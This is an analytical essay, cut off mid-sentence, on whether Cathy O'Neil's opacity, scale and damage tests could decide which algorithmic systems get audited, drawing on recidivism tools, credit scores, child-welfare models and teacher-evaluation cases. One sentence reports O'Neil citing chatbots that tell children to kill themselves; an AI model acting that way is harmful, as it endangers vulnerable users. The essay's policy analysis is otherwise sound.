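# Can O'Neil's three tests for Weapons of Math Destruction decide which AI systems must be audited?

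## The three tests and what a screen for audits has to do

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician who worked as an analyst at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw during the 2008 financial crisis and then as a data scientist in online advertising. She drew on those jobs in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016), a book about the statistical models that schools, courts, employers and lenders use to judge people. She calls the worst of these models Weapons of Math Destruction, or WMDs. By "model" she means any simplified picture of a process that helps somebody predict what will happen, whether it runs on a computer or in a person's head. A WMD is a model that is opaque, works or could work at large scale, and damages the people it judges. Her opening example is a Washington teacher who lost her job over a score that nobody could explain to her.

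Regulators, cities and companies now have long lists of automated systems in use and can afford to have outsiders examine only some of them. O'Neil did not write her book to solve this problem, but her three tests seem to offer a ready-made way to choose. How well they would work depends a great deal on their exact wording and on how strictly she applies them herself.

### Three questions for a prison questionnaire

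The book's first chapter turns the marks into questions and applies them to the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, or LSI–R, a questionnaire for prisoners, dating from 1995, that predicts their risk of recidivism, or offending again. Some items bear directly on that risk, such as the number of prior convictions or the role of drugs and alcohol in the offence. Others ask about the prisoner's first involvement with the police, and whether friends and relatives have criminal records. Statisticians gave more points to answers that correlated more closely with reoffending, and the total places each prisoner in a high, medium or low risk group. Rhode Island used the result only to choose people for programmes to reduce reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado used it to guide their sentences.

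O'Neil's first test is whether a model is "opaque, or even invisible", and a model can be opaque even to people who know it is judging them. By this test, the LSI–R is opaque although prisoners fill in the questionnaire themselves. She thinks most of them suspect that their answers may count against them, but officials keep quiet about the questionnaire's purpose because prisoners who knew it would answer like model citizens. The prisoners also don't learn their risk scores.

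O'Neil words her second question in several ways: does the model work against the subject's interest, is it unfair, and does it "damage or destroy lives"? These questions can have different answers. A speeding fine works against the driver's interest but may be fair, and a crooked scoring rule in a pub quiz is unfair but ruins nobody's life. For the LSI–R, O'Neil answers mainly on fairness. A judge would not let a prosecutor bring up a defendant's brother's criminal record or the crime rate in his neighbourhood, but the questionnaire lets facts of that kind influence the sentence. The item about early police contact is also unfair. She cites New York figures in which black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 percent of the population but 40.6 percent of police stop-and-frisk checks, with more than 90 percent of those stopped innocent. She adds that a longer sentence can itself make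 reoffending more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true.

The chapter doesn't count the prisoners who got longer sentences because of their scores. O'Neil grants that recidivism models make sentencing more consistent and lower the average sentence. Her case for damage rests on what goes into the score, which is weaker evidence than outcomes. But this evidence is more practical for someone screening forty systems, because a person can read a questionnaire in an afternoon without any outcome data.

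She also admits that secrecy makes the second question, about damage, "extra hard to definitively answer". The more a company hides about its system, the more clearly the system is opaque, and the more likely it is that the answer on damage will be "don't know". Somebody has to decide how to count that answer.

The third question is whether the model has "the capacity to grow exponentially". At least twenty-four states used the LSI–R, so it had already grown. Scale matters to O'Neil because a widely used model sets norms with something close to the force of law, as when a bad credit score counts against a person with landlords and employers. She summarizes the three tests as "Opacity, Scale, and Damage", and she judges that the LSI–R meets all of them.

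### The models she approves of

O'Neil finds no fault with two other models in the chapter. Baseball clubs use statistics to decide where fielders should stand and which pitcher should face which batter. O'Neil considers these models fair partly because anyone can look up the hits and strikeouts that go into them. The data concern the game itself, so the models need few proxies of the kind lenders use when they judge a borrower by zip code. Statisticians can find their errors by checking the results of twelve or thirteen games a day. The players also share the aim of winning the World Series.

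The second is the mental model O'Neil uses when she cooks for her family. She knows that one son loves chicken and hates hamburgers, that another will eat only the pasta, and that she has to limit Pop-Tarts. If the children questioned an assumption, she would explain it, and if pressed, they would probably admit that they want much the same things from dinner as she does. She also says the model is "highly unlikely to scale".

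Baseball's models fare less clearly on the three tests than O'Neil suggests. They cover an entire professional sport, and a player they undervalue can lose money when his contract comes up, which O'Neil partly concedes when she jokes about players who quibble with their valuations. She clears baseball because it is open, but her standard for openness is mild. Everyone need only understand "more or less" how the clubs interpret the statistics, even though one club may value home runs more than another. A prisoner can also guess, more or less, why the LSI–R includes questions about his convictions, but in his case she treats being unable to see the weights as decisive.

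O'Neil's other reasons for favoring baseball models (relevant data, constant correction, a common goal) lie outside the three tests. The tests therefore omit much of what she uses to tell a good model from a bad one.

### "Room for quibbles"

O'Neil expected objections. She writes that the three marks will all be present in her examples "to one degree or another", and then relaxes each of them.

Some prisoners can see their LSI–R scores, but the LSI–R still counts as opaque because they cannot see how their answers produced the number. This reading of opacity is sensible, but it covers an enormous number of systems. O'Neil herself says that opaque models are the rule and clear ones very much the exception, so the opacity test does little to narrow down which systems must be audited.

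On scale, O'Neil concedes that a couple of her WMDs are "not huge, at least not yet", but she counts them because they could grow. Her family-meal model shows how hard potential growth is to judge. She imagines writing her cooking rules into a computer program that others could run, and software is easy to copy. She says the model stays small because neither Walmart nor the Agriculture Department would want to impose it on anybody. This forecast about demand may well be right for family meals, but a city official would have to make the same kind of forecast about a hiring tool from a start-up with three customers.

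O'Neil is less precise about damage than about the other two tests. WMDs help some people get into Harvard, find cheap loans or serve shorter jail sentences, but she argues that these benefits don't excuse them, because what matters is "that so many suffer". She does not say how many people must suffer, or whether a large benefit to most people could ever outweigh a grave harm to a few.

These exceptions only add systems. That is no problem for a writer gathering cautionary examples, but if a city has money for five audits a year, most of its list could qualify.

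### Screens, audits and two kinds of mistake

A screen is a quick first check that sorts systems into those that must be audited and those that need not be. It does not have to prove that a system does harm. The book describes a similar tool with a different purpose. The mathematician Mira Bernstein built a model that scans industrial supply chains and scores products for the likelihood that forced labour went into them. O'Neil writes that the model "merely points to suspicious places", and people then question the supplier. Some suppliers turn out to be legitimate. O'Neil notes that "every model produces false positives", and these are reported back to Bernstein, who can learn from them.

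The audit is the slower and more expensive step that follows. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the word "audit" has no settled meaning for algorithms, and a law that uses it may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. *Auditing AI* (2026), a book by eleven specialists, defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or norms that concern an AI system (quoted in French in Guillaud's *Auditer l'IA*, 2026). This definition doesn't specify who does the evaluating. An external audit is done by a body independent of those who built the system and those who use it.

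Such a body may get very little help from a system's owner. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and one of the eleven, contrasts AI audits with financial audits in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). A company under a financial audit has to hand over its data, but people who audit AI typically work from the outside, without the owner's cooperation, by probing a system and measuring its outputs. Metaxa would like regulators to compel cooperation, and lawmakers to require public audits wherever organisations use AI in high-stakes settings.

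Metaxa's early example is SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept disappearing from its search results. They compiled the evidence, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". So an audit can happen without a screen when the injured parties can gather evidence and press their case, as the airlines could. The people harmed in O'Neil's examples are prisoners, hourly workers and people with low credit scores, whom she calls "nearly voiceless". They may not even know that a system scored them. This seems to be the best reason for having a screen, since it can pick out a system before anyone complains.

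A screen can pass a harmful system, which is a missed case (false negative), or send a harmless one to audit, which is a false alarm (false positive). Suppose a city runs 100 systems and 10 of them do serious harm. A screen that flags 30 systems, including 8 of the harmful ones, produces 2 missed cases and 22 false alarms. The false alarms cost money, but the city discovers them because each one ends in an audit that finds no harm. Nobody audits the other 70 systems, so the 2 missed cases go unnoticed until the damage becomes obvious or the city checks a few of the systems it passed.

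O'Neil's own sorting may have produced a missed case. Near the end of the book she praises a model from Eckerd, a child and family services nonprofit, that identifies the households where children are most likely to be abused. She says the model would be unfair if it were used against parents, and that it is much more likely to target the poor. But because its goal is to help children, she writes, "a potential WMD turns benign". Her evidence comes from Hillsborough County, Florida, where nine children died from abuse in the two years before the model's launch in 2013 and none in the two years after. That is encouraging, but a before-and-after count from one county cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes there.

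Illinois then adopted the tool under the name Rapid Safety Feedback. Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017) quotes the Chicago Tribune's report that the program gave more than 4,100 children a 90 percent or greater probability of death or injury, including 369 at 100 percent, and that the alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Taken literally, those scores predicted that at least 3,690 children would die or be injured within two years. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the program also failed to flag high-risk cases, some of which ended in a child's death. In its account of the state's decision to drop the software, The Chronicle of Social Change quotes the head of the state agency, who told the Tribune that it was not "predicting any of the bad cases".

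Eckerd Connects (the nonprofit's current name) replied that the language on the state's portal had been confusing, and that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. It also recommended that experienced professionals trained in its model, not front-line caseworkers, use the information. The percentage is a fair answer to the complaint about volume, but it doesn't address the children whom the program did not flag. O'Neil called the model benign because its purpose was helpful, which is not evidence that the model worked.

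### What the book proposes

O'Neil never offered the three tests as the trigger for an audit. In her Conclusion, she calls for algorithmic audits "to disarm WMDs" and sketches how to begin, by studying a model's outputs from outside. But she assumes that somebody already knows which models are WMDs. A few pages later, after the Eckerd example, she writes that models built for good ends "must be open to audits" too, and that the data they use and the results of their targeting must be disclosed. A screen that exempted systems because they showed no sign of damage would exempt these models.

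O'Neil (2016) came closest to the idea of a screen in *Welcome to the Black Box*, an interview from the month her book appeared. She described her definition as "triage on the population of algorithms", a way to concentrate on the most worrying ones. For regulation, though, she used a different threshold. She hoped for rules on transparency and accountability that would apply once algorithms "rise to a certain level of impact". In the book, she likewise wants models with "a significant impact on our lives" to be open to the public. Impact is the only criterion in both places. Since the rules would require openness, it would be odd to use opacity to decide which systems they cover.

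The tests also have a timing problem. A review of the book, Loyola University Chicago's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, says that the definition identifies an interesting class of models without explaining how they come about, and that WMDs "are more easily recognized by their effects than by their causes". That is acceptable for a reader looking back over cases that went wrong, but a screen has to be applied before the audit, when nobody has yet measured the effects.

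### Later wordings, and the 2026 version

O'Neil has worded the tests differently nearly every time she has presented them. In the book's Introduction, she calls WMDs "opaque, unquestioned, and unaccountable", and adds scale. In the September 2016 interview, she called them "widespread, mysterious, and destructive". That December, the Los Angeles Times (2016) listed scale, secrecy and the capacity to do harm. In her 2017 TED talk, transcribed in Naked Capitalism's *Data Scientist Cathy O'Neil* (2017), she called them "secret, important and destructive".

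The differences between these versions would matter in a rule, though they hardly matter in a popular talk. For example, a system that decides a very grave matter for two hundred people a year is important but not widespread. An official can also judge from a system's description whether it could do harm, whereas "destructive" suggests that it already has victims. The Los Angeles Times version is probably the easiest of these to apply before an audit.

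The latest rewording goes further. In July 2026 Jon Krohn, the host of the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), asked whether large language models and other recent AI called for a sequel. O'Neil answered that secrecy and unaccountability make an algorithm terrifying, rather than complexity or technical progress. By unaccountability she means that nobody in particular is in charge of checking whether the system is right or of dealing with its mistakes. Her third reason was that people have to use these systems ("They don't have choices"), which Krohn described as not being able to opt out. The systems themselves "could be flow charts". Recidivism scores, which still terrify her most, are "simple as pie", in some cases just a questionnaire and a sum.

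Complexity is not one of the three tests, and the book approves of the smoke alarm, which it treats as a model with a single variable. Saying outright that complexity is not required still helps, because then no one can excuse a system as only a spreadsheet.

Opacity, now called secrecy, is the only one of the three tests still on this list. Unaccountability appears in the book's Introduction but never became one of the three tests. Lack of choice is new and covers some of what scale covered, since an applicant can refuse one employer's personality test but can hardly avoid a test that every employer in town uses. Unaccountability and lack of choice also look easier to check than damage. A deployer, the organisation that uses a system on people, can state on a form who answers for the system's errors and whether a person may refuse it and get a decision some other way. But the new list does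 not fit all of O'Neil's own examples. In the same answer, she included chatbots that tell children to kill themselves among the most terrifying algorithms, and children mostly open those by choice.

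## Deciding what is being screened: the model, the product or the use

O'Neil applies her tests to "models", but a city official is more likely to have a list of product names, contracts and departments. One model can be part of several products, and customers can use a product in ways its makers never planned. The official therefore has to decide what counts as one item before asking whether it is opaque, large or damaging. That decision can change the answer, as O'Neil's chapter on credit shows.

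### Credit records in lending, marketing and hiring

The mathematician Earl Isaac and the engineer Bill Fair devised the FICO score to estimate the risk that a borrower will default on a loan. O'Neil contrasts it with the judgment of a small-town banker in the 1950s, who might hold an applicant's race or her father's criminal record against her. The FICO formula uses only the borrower's finances, mostly debts and bill payments. It predicted defaults far better than the bankers had and opened lending to millions of new customers.

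O'Neil considers FICO scores largely sound, partly because the model gets corrective feedback. Lenders see which borrowers default, and if people with high scores default more often than the model predicts, FICO and the credit agencies can adjust it. (Lenders don't see whether the people they turned away would have repaid, a gap O'Neil doesn't discuss.) She also calls the scores "relatively transparent", since FICO's website explains how to improve one, and US law lets people see the credit report behind their score and have mistakes corrected.

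The legal right can be slow to use in practice. O'Neil cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission finding that 5 percent of consumers, or about ten million people, had a credit report error serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. A Mississippi woman spent two years trying to get the credit agency Experian to delete a $40,000 debt she no longer owed, and succeeded only after a call to the state's attorney general. Still, she knew the debt was on her file and whom to complain to.

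People judged by what O'Neil calls "e-scores" know neither. Companies assemble these scores from zip codes, web browsing, recent purchases and whatever else they can buy. Neustar helps call centres rank callers by how profitable they look, and callers at the bottom wait longer. Unlike a FICO score, which is based on the borrower's own behaviour, an e-score is based on the behaviour of similar people. If the system sends a valuable customer to the back of the queue, nobody finds out, so the error isn't corrected. O'Neil classes e-scores as WMDs.

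US law helped to create e-scores by barring companies from using credit scores for marketing. Companies use e-scores instead. An official who listed only credit scores would find the regulated product but miss its unregulated substitute.

E-scores and FICO scores are different models, and comparing their inputs could tell them apart. Credit checks in hiring are harder to identify this way because employers use the same data as lenders. O'Neil cites a survey by the Society for Human Resource Management in which nearly half of US employers looked at applicants' credit reports. Employers must ask permission, but many won't consider anyone who refuses. In a 2012 survey on credit card debt in low- and middle-income families, one in ten participants had heard from employers that their credit history had ruled them out. People who can't get a job then fall further behind on bills, which makes their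 credit record worse. Credit is also linked to wealth, and wealth to race. Fifteen percent of white households had zero or negative net worth, compared with more than a third of black and Hispanic households.

The same credit history passes for loans and dating but fails for hiring. A credit report may be just as accurate for an employer as for a lender, but much of what made it acceptable in lending is missing. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays, but an employer who rejects an applicant over an old debt never finds out how well that person would have worked. The law requires employers to tell applicants when credit problems disqualified them, though O'Neil suspects that some just say other candidates were more qualified. She is relaxed about a dating site that matches people by credit score, because its customers know what they're getting into.

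O'Neil does not always distinguish credit scores from credit reports in this chapter, and the difference matters for a screen. Some employers turn the report into their own score, but others may have a recruiter read it. The second practice involves no software to register, so a list of models would omit it.

### A child-abuse model in other hands

O'Neil was judging a use when she cleared Eckerd's child-abuse model because it directed help to children. Her account of that use leaves out the possibility that a child would be removed, which few parents would regard as help. Bryan Lindert, then Eckerd's senior quality director, told a congressional subcommittee that the software picked out open cases that resembled past deaths, and that experienced staff then reviewed the casework and coached the people responsible for it (Lindert, 2016, *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse*).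 An excerpt from a federal commission's report, attached to his testimony, lists extra home visits, better safety plans and access to services among the results, and adds that "If necessary, the child is removed."

The testimony also makes the Hillsborough record look less impressive. The commission dates the nine deaths from 2009 to 2011, a longer and earlier period than O'Neil gives, and the model launched in January 2013. In between, Eckerd took over the county's whole child welfare system and reviewed all 1,500 open cases. The later run without abuse deaths covers only the children in Eckerd's programme. Four infants outside the programme died in the county in 2015. Two died during the investigation stage, which the sheriff's office handles, and two died in unsafe sleeping conditions, deaths the sheriff's office did not attribute to abuse.

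The Chronicle of Social Change's *Rapid Safety Feedback's Rapid Ascent* reported that Florida and nine other states were using the tool or preparing to. Eckerd's technology partner, Mindshare, was building "the prediction piece" separately for each state, so the states were getting one product with several different models.

Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reports that Illinois also changed the use, by sending the alerts to front-line caseworkers who had no training in the system. The data had entry errors and missing information, and state rules required the agency to erase allegations it had judged unfounded. Eckerd Connects argued that better data would have produced different results. That may be true, but Illinois used the model with its own data. The state would have learned little about the system it was about to use from an assessment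 of the model as Eckerd ran it in Tampa.

The missed cases may not have been the state director's only reason for dropping the tool in 2017. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool* cites the contract, which her predecessor had awarded without competitive bids. A blog post, Child Welfare Monitor's *A potentially lifesaving algorithm in Allegheny County, PA*, attributes the decision to the owners' refusal to share the model's details. The director told Hurley (2018), in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, that predictive analytics was still "a good tool", and praised Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for being open about its own system.

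*Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021), a survey for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found that Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma had dropped the Eckerd tool, as Illinois had. Alaska cited "questionable results", and Ohio decided to review a wider range of cases than the algorithm picked out. Florida, Indiana and New Hampshire were still using it. A state can abandon software for many reasons, so these decisions don't prove that the tool did harm. There is some direct evidence that it didn't do much good. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites a study in which it failed to reduce later maltreatment.

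A screen that exempted systems with a good purpose would have missed all of these deployments, because almost every deployer can state one. In child welfare, the help itself can expose a family to investigation. Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme scores newborns so that staff can offer services to the families most at risk. Samant and colleagues point out that those staff must by law report any maltreatment they see, so accepting help also raises a family's chance of being reported. A commissioner of New York City's child welfare agency told Hurley she worried about "widening the net under the guise that we are going to help them". Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* describes a New York mother who went to the police because her baby's father had assaulted her and ended up in the child welfare system herself.

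The think tank FREOPP (2026) makes a reasonable case for such tools, arguing that emergency room visits, police calls and dismissed reports may each look minor but still be alarming when seen together. But the tools' purpose is a poor reason to skip the audit. A lawyer for the ACLU of Pennsylvania used a better criterion when she cautiously praised Allegheny's hotline tool, noting that staff used it only to decide which calls to investigate, "not to remove a child". A screening form can apply the same criterion by including a question about the worst that can happen to someone after a bad score, and Eckerd would have had to include losing a child in its answer.

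### Three possible units

An official drawing up the list could make each entry a model, a product or a use case. A use case here means one system put to one purpose, by one kind of user, for one group of people.

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Faults in the formula or its data that travel wherever the model goes, such as scoring people by zip code | Harm that comes from the use, such as rejecting job applicants over old debts | The developer |
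| Product | Faults in what the vendor builds around the model, such as a confusing risk alert | Differences between customers, and anything an organisation built for itself | The vendor |
| Use case | What the output does to people in one setting, including who acts on it | A fault spread thinly over many small uses | The deployer |

In her later work, O'Neil clearly favours screening the use. ORCAA, the algorithm auditing company she founded in 2016, begins its audits with a step called "Fix a Use Case", as she told a US Senate forum in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023). The auditor establishes where, when and how an organisation uses the system, who uses it and for whom, and what decisions it is used to make, before asking the affected groups how it could fail them. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends auditing large language models the same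 way, one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest.

ORCAA's clients bring a system they already want examined, so its method doesn't have to cover a long list. A screen does have to cover one, and listing each use separately makes it longer. The LSI–R would need one entry for choosing prisoners for programmes in Rhode Island and another for guiding sentences in Idaho. Eckerd would need separate entries for its reviews of children at risk of death and for its Colorado project, which predicts which children will return to foster care. The extra entries add paperwork, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on these differences in use.

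The more serious difficulty is that many small uses can add up to a large one. Suppose forty employers each run 500 applicants a year through the same vendor's personality test. Each entry looks modest, yet the test judges 20,000 people a year. Each use-case entry should therefore name the product and, where the deployer knows it, the model and version, so that the official can add the entries up. This would also make it harder for a deployer to split one large system into many harmless-looking pieces. Each new purpose should require a new entry. Otherwise, a credit report introduced for lending will end up being used in hiring without another review.

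The deployer has to report because nobody else knows who acts on the output. But a deployer may know very little about the model, and may lose access to what information it has. In July 2021 the journalist Todd Feathers asked Maine for its Eckerd risk scores, broken down by race, gender and disability. The state replied that it no longer used the model and so had no access to the portal or the data (Feathers 2021, *Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback aggregate data*). Feathers had quoted a contract term under which the state alone owned all data associated with the portal, but ownership evidently didn't guarantee access. A reporting rule needs to make vendors supply the technical facts, and make deployers keep their own copy of the scores after the contract ends.

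### Where the list comes from

The US federal government already lists its AI by use case. The list began with a 2020 executive order, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, and a law and a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) now also require it. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the latest edition has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts only 1,818 that had reached deployment or a pilot, so someone screening systems already in use could set aside about half the list.

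Some of the reported growth may come from better reporting rather than new uses. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133 use cases for 2024, which would make the increase 69 percent. NASA alone reported 425, a rise of about 2,260 percent according to FedScoop, which implies that it had listed around 18 before. NASA probably didn't acquire 400 AI systems in a year. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings whether the overall rise came from new uses or better reporting, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." If so, earlier inventories left out many uses, and agencies that haven't improved their reporting as NASA seems to have done may still be leaving them out.

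Some of the gaps are deliberate. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* covers "publicly releasable" uses and exempts some agencies. For 2025 OMB also created a separate category for common commercial AI tools, so the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* has one file of individual uses and another of consolidated ones. This saves agencies from describing every employee's use of a chatbot, but it means that the tools with the most possible uses are listed by product rather than by use. A chatbot that tidies up memos could share an entry with one that summarizes complaints against a benefit claimant.

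Even when an agency lists a system, the entry may give an official little information. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies in an earlier round and told 15 of them to add required information. FedScoop found that agencies still vary widely in how they disclose "high-impact" uses, which must follow minimum safeguards. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, quoted in FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, said the Justice Department's descriptions were too ambiguous to show how good a tool is or who audits it. An official could not apply O'Neil's tests to such an entry without asking the agency for more information.

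The federal list would not have contained either of this section's main examples, because private employers run the credit checks and state agencies ran the Eckerd tool. Local registers fill part of the gap. New York City's 2020 directory disclosed two predictive tools at its child welfare agency. For the country as a whole, Samant and colleagues had to combine news stories, agency reports, public records requests and a questionnaire to 54 ACLU affiliates, 47 of which answered.

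Even that search covered only systems that make predictions from historical data, so it excluded Structured Decision Making, a set of assessment forms that 34 states and Washington, D.C., use. Samant and colleagues acknowledge that these forms are algorithms too. One version in California includes a question about a caregiver's arrest history, much as the LSI–R includes questions about a prisoner's family. A list restricted to "AI" would exclude the forms for the same reason, and O'Neil's tests would never be applied to them.

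Purchasing records are an obvious way to check what departments report, but they are also incomplete. Illinois paid for its Eckerd system, a $366,000 programme according to the Associated Press, so it would have had an invoice. In most of the other states outside Florida, charities paid for the rollout, so a search of state spending could have missed it. It is safer to start from decisions, by asking each department what it grants, refuses, investigates or removes, and what its staff look at before acting. The answers would include the vendor's risk score, as well as the paper form and the credit report.

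## Testing for opacity

Once a use case is on the list, the screener can ask whether the system is opaque, but the answer depends on who is trying to understand it. The person it judges may not know it exists. The deployer may see only a score, and a regulator may have only a product name. The developer can usually read all the code, but even developers of large language models can't trace how a model arrives at a particular answer.

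O'Neil's opacity test is about what the person being judged can see. That is a sensible place to start, since that person is the one harmed, but a screener also needs to know what the deployer can see. Someone with a complaint at least has somebody to ask if the deployer understands the system; otherwise, neither of them can find a mistake.

### Secrecy, skill and machine learning

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist who studies technology, described three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Companies and governments hide some systems to stay ahead of competitors or avoid scrutiny. Other systems are opaque to most people because few can read code. The third source is machine learning, in which software sets its own weights from examples. The resulting calculation can involve so many interacting numbers that even a specialist can't restate it as reasons. Burrell illustrates this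 with a spam filter and a program that recognises handwritten digits.

O'Neil's test is mostly about deliberate secrecy. In her opening example, a Washington school district fired Sarah Wysocki, a teacher with excellent reviews, along with 205 others in 2011. Half of Wysocki's evaluation came from a value-added model, which estimates how much of pupils' progress in tests is due to their teacher. A consultancy had built the model, and O'Neil describes its contents as a closely guarded corporate secret. When teachers asked what went into the scores, officials told them that it was an algorithm and very complex, which put many of them off. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics and so probably had the skill to follow an explanation, kept asking for months until an administrator told her to wait for a technical report.

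Machine learning plays almost no part in the test, since the LSI–R only adds up points.

A screener should note why a system is opaque, because the remedies differ. A regulator can order a company to disclose what it hides, or hire an expert to read the code. Neither step helps much with a model that its own developers can't explain, so an examiner has to judge it by its results.

### Four questions for the paperwork

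The standard O'Neil applies to the LSI–R counts any system with a hidden formula as opaque, and almost every system fails it. Four narrower questions distinguish better between systems, and a screener can answer each of them from documents the deployer should already have.

| Question | Document to ask for | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Are people told? | The notice or form they receive | It names the system and the decision it will affect, and they get it before the decision |
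| Can they see the inputs and the reasons? | A real decision letter, with the name removed | A person could use it to spot a wrong fact or a wrong calculation |
| Can they contest the result? | The appeal procedure and a count of past appeals | Somebody with the power to change the result hears the case in time, and some results do change |
| May outsiders test the system? | The contract with the vendor | An independent examiner may see the data, run the system and publish the findings |

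If the deployer can't produce the document, the answer is no.

The second question is about reasons, which a deployer can give without publishing any code. O'Neil imagines an usher at an open-air concert who tells people they can't sit in the first ten rows. The rule seems unreasonable until the usher explains that the rows are for people in wheelchairs, and the audience can understand that without seeing the seating plan.

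These questions distinguish FICO scores from the LSI–R, although both have secret formulas. FICO scores pass the first three questions because borrowers know about the scores and can see and correct the credit reports behind them. They do poorly only on the fourth. The LSI–R fails the first two because its purpose and scoring are hidden from prisoners.

### Houston's teacher scores

The pass mark for the second question comes from a court case about another value-added model. From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the test-score growth of each teacher's pupils with the state average, divided the difference by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), and sorted teachers into five bands. The district counted teachers who scored −2 or lower as ineffective, aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of them, and judged principals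 partly on progress towards that goal.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the Houston school district in 2014. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it had never checked the scores or hired anyone to do so. It also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. Even when somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed the other scores.

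The US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away property without due process of law, and most of these teachers had contracts that counted as property. Earlier cases required a school to give a teacher its reasons for dismissal "in sufficient detail" for her to show any error. The judge found that the evidence amply supported the teachers' claim that Houston had not done this, and refused to throw the claim out.

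The secrecy of the scores was a legal problem regardless of the model's quality, and the judge did not find that the scores were wrong. The opinion treats accuracy narrowly, as a matter of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data, and separates this from whether the score measured good teaching. The teachers lost on that second question because the judge rejected their claim that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching. The judge also did not require SAS to reveal its trade secrets. If a public body can't fire people fairly with a secret formula, it has to stop using the formula for that purpose, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

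Education Week (2017) reported that the two sides settled in October 2017. Houston, which had ended its contract with SAS the year before, agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The American Federation of Teachers, the local union's national parent, said in a statement that this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards. This is the winning side's account, but if it is true, the vendor's business apparently depended on nobody being able to check the scores.

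The case has limited reach because it never went to trial and because due process binds only public bodies. A private employer using the same software would not have faced a due process claim.

### COMPAS and a formula with two variables

Wisconsin's Supreme Court had been more tolerant of secrecy in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, and Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the formula. The court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his score. Houston teachers had no way to check the data on the pupils used for comparison.

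Neither court asked whether the hidden formula was any better than an open one. Dressel and Farid (2018) examined that question in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. Their simple linear predictor, in effect a weighted sum of two facts about each defendant, performed almost as well as COMPAS. The two facts were age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), which also reports that COMPAS had by then assessed more than one million offenders.

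Dressel and Farid wrote that COMPAS had 137 features. Its owner, Equivant, replied that the risk score used only six inputs and that the rest of the questionnaire served other purposes. Secrecy apparently led two researchers who had studied the tool closely to overestimate the number of inputs by a factor of twenty.

Most of the later argument was about a different part of the study. Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. These participants predicted reoffending with 62 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, a group of court and corrections researchers, replied that COMPAS had been more accurate than the individual participants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*. They got nearly the same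 result under similar conditions, but algorithms outperformed people in the three other datasets they examined.

These replies restore some of the case for using statistics rather than unaided judgment, but they do little to justify secrecy, since a published two-variable formula is also a statistical tool. The comparison is limited because the defendants all came from one Florida county, and a different population might need more than two variables.

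Dressel and Farid could test COMPAS without seeing its inner workings because ProPublica journalists had used public records requests to collect scores and records of later arrests, and had published the data. The fourth question covers data as well as code because an outsider who has a system's scores and knows what happened afterwards can learn a great deal about it without its formula.

### Gaming and trade secrets

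Deployers usually defend keeping a formula secret by arguing either that people would game it or that competitors would copy it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) answer both arguments. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has different interests and is hard to watch. Here the public is the principal, and the organisations that build and use the systems are its agents. These organisations benefit from secrecy whether or not the public does.

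They use "gaming" to mean behaviour that makes people look more deserving than they are. A job applicant who invents work experience is gaming. One who takes a course that the job requires has improved, and a woman who removes signs of her gender because the software wrongly marks women down has corrected an error. Disclosure would encourage all three, so a deployer who objects to disclosure has to explain why the gaming would outweigh the improvements and corrections.

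Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

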